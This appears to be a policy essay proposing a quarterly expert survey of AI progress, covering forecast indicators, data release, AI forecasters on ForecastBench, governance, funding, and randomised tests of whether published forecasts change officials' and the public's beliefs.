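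For each core indicator, the organisers would also publish an expected path, a line from the current value to the panel's median forecast. Readers could then see mid-year whether progress is ahead of expectations. A smooth line is a simplification, because progress jumps when new models are released, but asking panelists for quarterly forecasts would add dozens of numbers to the questionnaire.

Each panelist would also guess two other groups' median answers to one core question, with a small prize for accuracy. These guesses would show whether the groups understand each other. However, panelists who have read the previous results may just repeat them, so the organisers would also need to ask people outside the panel the same question.

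### The calendar and the data

The survey would open on the second Monday of February, May, August and November and close ten days later. Everyone, including the companies whose staff are on the panel, would see the results at the same time a week after that. Because the date is known, officials can assume that their counterparts have seen the results too. But important news can arrive just after a survey closes, and readers would then have to wait three months for forecasts that take it into account.

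The organisers would publish every answer with an ID number and the time of the reply, but no name. Outsiders could then find mistakes. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated scores from 423,396 published forecasts on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict events, and found a problem in how the scores change over time. Even without names, a colleague might recognise who made an unusual forecast in a small group of company staff, so the public file should leave out written explanations and employers' names.

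### A sample release

LEAP's spring 2026 question about the 80% time horizon illustrates what a release would look like. The last two rows are invented to show the format.

| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | |
|---|---|
| Record when the survey opened (20 April 2026) | 1.5 hours |
| Median forecast for 31 December 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 |
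| Doubling time that the experts' median implies | 7 months |
| Expected path, experts | 1.9 hours on 30 June, 2.5 on 30 September, 3.4 on 31 December |
| Latest measurement (8 May 2026) | 3.1 hours, when the expected path stood at 1.6 |
| Middle half of experts' central forecasts | 2.4 to 5 hours |
| Experts' guess of the public's median | 2 hours |

The path assumes steady percentage growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between 20 April and the end of the year requires growth of about 0.32% a day, which gives 1.6 hours after 18 days. The pace ratio over those 18 days would be about 13, but a single new model caused the whole jump, so the release should not include a ratio until at least a quarter has passed.

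Two sentences would appear above the table: "The record doubled in under three weeks. Experts had expected that to take about seven months." Simple messages seem to be enough to change people's expectations. *Monetary Policy Communications and their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2019) found that telling Americans one figure about inflation changed their expectations about as much as showing them the Federal Reserve's full policy statement.

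### Replacing a measure that has worn out

The organisers would start looking for a replacement for a measure when the best score on it passes 80% of the maximum, or when its makers warn that it is becoming unreliable, as METR did for time horizons above 16 hours. They would then run both measures for at least two rounds and test at least five models on each, which means paying for two sets of tests at once. Forecasts recorded on the old measure would still resolve on it. If its makers stop publishing it, those forecasts would resolve by a conversion formula that the organisers had announced beforehand.

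A series can also lose its meaning while its name stays the same. ForecastBench turns accuracy into an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √B),

where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Dominus points out that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not changed them since. Their index for questions from prediction markets nevertheless fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the benchmark had added harder questions and these shifted the scale. In March, the same data file had switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, without renaming its columns. A survey of AI progress should therefore print the original figure beside any index and mark every break in the series.

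### AI forecasters between rounds

AI systems could supply forecasts during the three months between rounds if they were accurate enough. In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

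In July 2026, about four months before that central date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. LEAP's panelists had expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Those dates may still be right, because matching superforecasters is easier than clearly beating them.

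Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, rejects the comparison between human and AI forecasts. The human forecasts come from one session in 2024, when people worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although earlier trials had shown that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

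A contest with fresh human forecasts addresses part of this objection. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the selection of bots also mattered. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks it is close.

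Good Judgment's complaint about copying is more serious for a survey of AI progress. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than repeating the price would have. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own standard models had a typical index score of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With the price, their typical score was 68.1, but copying the price would have earned 70.9.

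Those standard models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the figures understate what AI can do. But most questions about AI progress have no actively traded market for an AI forecaster to copy, so it would probably stay near the panel's last median instead.

The survey could use AI forecasters under three conditions. First, the organisers would report the AI forecasts as a separate group and never include them in the human medians. Second, they would run each system twice, with and without access to the panel's earlier answers, and publish both results so that readers could see how much the system relied on those answers. Third, the systems would forecast the panel's next medians as well as the indicators. A good prediction of those medians would be evidence of what officials or researchers believe, unlike an AI's own view of the time horizon, and the organisers could score the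 prediction within three months.

### Who should run it and who should pay

Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, found that scientific advice is more likely to lead to action when the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and reasoning. Salient advice tells its users what they need to know in time to use it. Legitimate advice comes from a process that treats people with different interests and values fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, involving staff of AI companies would make the survey more credible to engineers but less legitimate to people who distrust those companies.

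An AI company would therefore be a poor host, even with good data. A government agency would have the skill and could keep the exercise going, but other countries might suspect it of serving national interests. A university or an independent institute seems the best choice, with a committee from several countries to approve the questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' study shows that official bodies can take part without endorsing the result. Its lead author works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and its first page states that the views are not the bank's.

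Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, drew lessons from climate assessments for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections. They recommend that the people who will have to act on the findings help design the process, which supports letting officials propose questions. They warn that involving these people brings in politics, and that a panel needs rules on conflicts of interest and on correcting errors. The choice of parent body also affects which government departments take part. If a trade organisation hosted an AI survey, trade ministries would probably respond, but security ministries might not.

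The staff could be small, since the IPCC's secretariat has only 15 people. The safest source of money would be a common fund supported by several governments and foundations. None would provide more than a quarter of the total, and each would commit for at least five years so that it couldn't stop the survey after one unwelcome result. Companies would pay only through a general levy, if at all. Hughes and colleagues describe a trust fund that pays for delegates and experts from poorer countries to attend IPCC meetings, and an AI survey would need something similar to recruit panelists in those countries. Raising money this way is slow. It would help if at least one contributor used the results in its own work, as central banks do.

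### Accuracy and sharing

A well-run survey can still have no effect. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who forecasts for paying clients, argues that making forecasts more accurate, faster and more plentiful will not by itself make them useful to decision-makers. Organisers should therefore measure success separately from accuracy, which gives four possible combinations of the two.

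| | Few people share the forecast | Most people share it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | A few readers benefit, but people who need to act together cannot | People can prepare, and can expect others to prepare |
| **Inaccurate** | Little harm, because few people act on it | Everyone makes the same mistake at the same time |

An inaccurate forecast that most people share is the worst result. Suppose ten agencies each have a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that AI is moving slowly. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten are unprepared is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all rely on one forecast that has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance is 30%. On average, three agencies are unprepared in both cases, but when they judge independently, the seven prepared agencies can help the other three. If the shared forecast is wrong, no agency is prepared to help the others,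 and nobody would be arguing that the forecast was wrong.

Organisers should publish ranges as prominently as medians, because readers who know that the panel gives a one in ten chance to much faster progress can prepare for it even if the median turns out badly wrong. Organisers should also judge accuracy over many questions, since one outcome outside its forecast range doesn't prove the forecast was bad.

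### Five tests of success

A forecasting exercise creates shared awareness only if people see the forecast, understand it, move their own beliefs towards it, learn what others believe, and still know these things weeks later.

The Federal Reserve's announcement of a new inflation strategy in 2020 failed at the first two. In *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed American households daily around the announcement. The share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within a few days. People who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly.

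People do change their beliefs when someone gives them information directly. In 2018, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber asked nearly 20,000 Americans what inflation they expected over the next year, gave randomly chosen groups different information, and asked again. The table shows how much each group's forecast changed relative to a control group's, in percentage points.

| What people read | Immediate change in expected inflation | Three months later |
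|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate (2.3%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | Gone |
| Federal Reserve's target (2%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | About a quarter left |
| Federal Reserve's forecast (1.9%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | About a quarter left |
| Federal Reserve's full statement | −1.2 | Gone |
| *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.5 | About half left |
| US population growth (2% over three years) | −0.2 to −0.3 | Gone |

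The last row shows a placebo. Population growth has little to do with inflation, so the small change shows how far people drift towards any number they have just read. The other effects were much larger, but all of them had disappeared after six months because people had forgotten what they read. Fewer than a fifth had known the target at the start, and almost 40% had thought it was 10% or more. Hardly anyone in that group remembered the correct figure six months after reading it.

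The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the official statement, though it was shorter and easier to read. People with no education beyond high school did not react to it. The researchers think this is because readers trusted the newspaper less, and in a later survey people rated newspapers as less credible than the government, friends or social media. The organisers of an AI survey should therefore send results directly to the people they want to reach and repeat the main figures every quarter, instead of relying on one round of news coverage.

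The experiment also shows that beliefs can converge when people receive the same information. Those who read the Federal Reserve's forecast gave little weight to their earlier views, so their answers ended up closer together. People whose inflation expectations rose because of what they read also spent more each month over the next six months, but bought fewer cars, houses and other expensive items.

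### What happens when people read AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI may be harder to communicate than facts about inflation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no date.

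People who read the 2026 forecast were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the 2060 one, and their views on when jobs would disappear stayed much the same. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment somewhat. Individually, only the 2060 forecast made people significantly more worried about job loss, perhaps because they found it easier to believe.

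With about 610 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so it would probably have found an effect as large as the roughly 0.4 produced by the simple inflation facts. But each reader saw one date, with no range, no record of earlier forecasts and no comparison with recent measurements. The experiment also took place before most of the progress that made short timelines more plausible. A release that shows how earlier forecasts turned out may be more convincing, though nobody has shown this.

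Newer experiments may help. The registered plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a June 2026 survey experiment, includes a choice to sign up for training as well as questions about opinions. *Anticipating AI*, which ran until September 2026, studies how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about learning, but its registration hides the design so that participants can't find out what is being tested.

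### A randomised test

The organisers could test their own release in a similar way, with three groups. The first would read a placebo text of the same length, with similar numbers, about another subject. The second would read the forecasts and the latest measurement. The third would also read what each group on the panel believes and a statement that everyone in a named profession is receiving the same text. That statement would have to be true. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether knowing about other people's beliefs has any further effect.

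Participants would then give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the 80% time horizon will pass some threshold by a stated date. The size of the test depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For each group,

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect. To detect a shift of 5 points when the standard deviation is 25,

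n = 2 × 7.84 × 625/25 = 392.

So each group needs about 390 people, and the whole test needs almost 1,200. A shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as the immediate effect of the *USA Today* article.

The last of the five tests needs far more people. If three quarters of a 5-point effect fades, as happened with the Federal Reserve's target, 1.25 points remain. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect a quarter the size takes 16 times as many, or about 6,300 in each group, and more if some don't return for the second interview. Asking everyone for their estimate before they read anything reduces the required number, by 36% if early and late answers have a correlation of 0.6.

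The average shift can also hide an effect. Suppose the published forecast is 40%, and two people start at 20% and 60%. If both move halfway toward it, they end at 30% and 50%. Their average hasn't changed, but each is now 10 points from the forecast instead of 20. The main result should therefore be the change in people's distance from the forecast.

Most countries have too few officials working on AI to fill this test's groups of 390, and the organisers can't keep half of them from seeing a public release for six weeks. They could get around both problems by randomising questions instead of people. In each round they would publish the results for two of the four rotating questions, chosen by lot, and hold back the other two for six weeks. They would then ask officials what the panel thinks about all four. If officials are no more accurate about the published results than about the hidden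 ones, publication hasn't taught them what the panel thinks. A year of this would cover only 16 questions, so the estimate of publication's effect would be rough, and some users would have to wait for answers they had asked for.

### What would count as failure

The organisers should fix the standard in advance, since almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. These thresholds are a starting point.

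| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| People saw it | After a year, the share of officials who recognise the latest release is less than 20 points above the share who "recognise" an invented one |
| They understood it | Fewer than 60% of readers can say whether progress is ahead of, behind or on the expected path |
| They moved towards it | The 95% interval for the change in distance from the forecast lies wholly below 5 points |
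| They can state what others believe | Readers guess other groups' medians no better than people who read the placebo |
| They still can weeks later | Less than half of the first effect remains after six weeks |

The third row separates failure from an unclear result. With 392 people in each group, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimated change of 1 point would rule out a 5-point effect, so it would count as failure. An estimate of 3 points would be inconclusive, and the organisers would need a larger test.

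Every simple fact in Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber's experiment would probably have failed the fifth standard within three months. That would be a fair judgement of a single message, but a quarterly survey repeats its figures, so the organisers should also compare people who have received one release with people who have received four. They should also check for false certainty by seeing whether readers' own ranges become narrower than the panel's, which would mean the release had made readers more certain than the experts.

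### What press coverage can prove

Most organisations measure their influence by counting mentions, which is much easier. The revised timelines of November 2026 show the limits of counting mentions. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast for fully automated AI research forward to 2027. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

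The article shows that news of shorter timelines quickly reached a publication for people who work in defence, but not that officials read or understood it. The phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" fits a 5% chance as well as the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave of AI being able to automate all office work before 2028.

Counts can also be too high. Nextgov, a sister site, republished Croxton's article, so a search finds the same story twice. A count of mentions would also include critics of the new timelines, such as Tadepalli.

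Finding the cause of a mention is even harder. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their revision, and the British parliamentary committee that wrote to Anthropic asked for that study. The committee's letter is evidence that METR's work reached legislators, but it is little evidence of the forecasts' influence. Timing can mislead as well. In a speech on November 3, quoted by Nextgov, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked Silicon Valley's "titans" for building AI that they themselves warn could cause human extinction. Lifland and colleagues published their new timelines a week later, so someone counting November's political statements about AI might wrongly attribute the speech to them.

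Low counts of mentions are easier to interpret than high ones. If no newspaper, agency or parliamentary committee has mentioned any of the first four releases, few people outside the panel have probably seen them, and the organisers can fix that before they pay for a randomised test.
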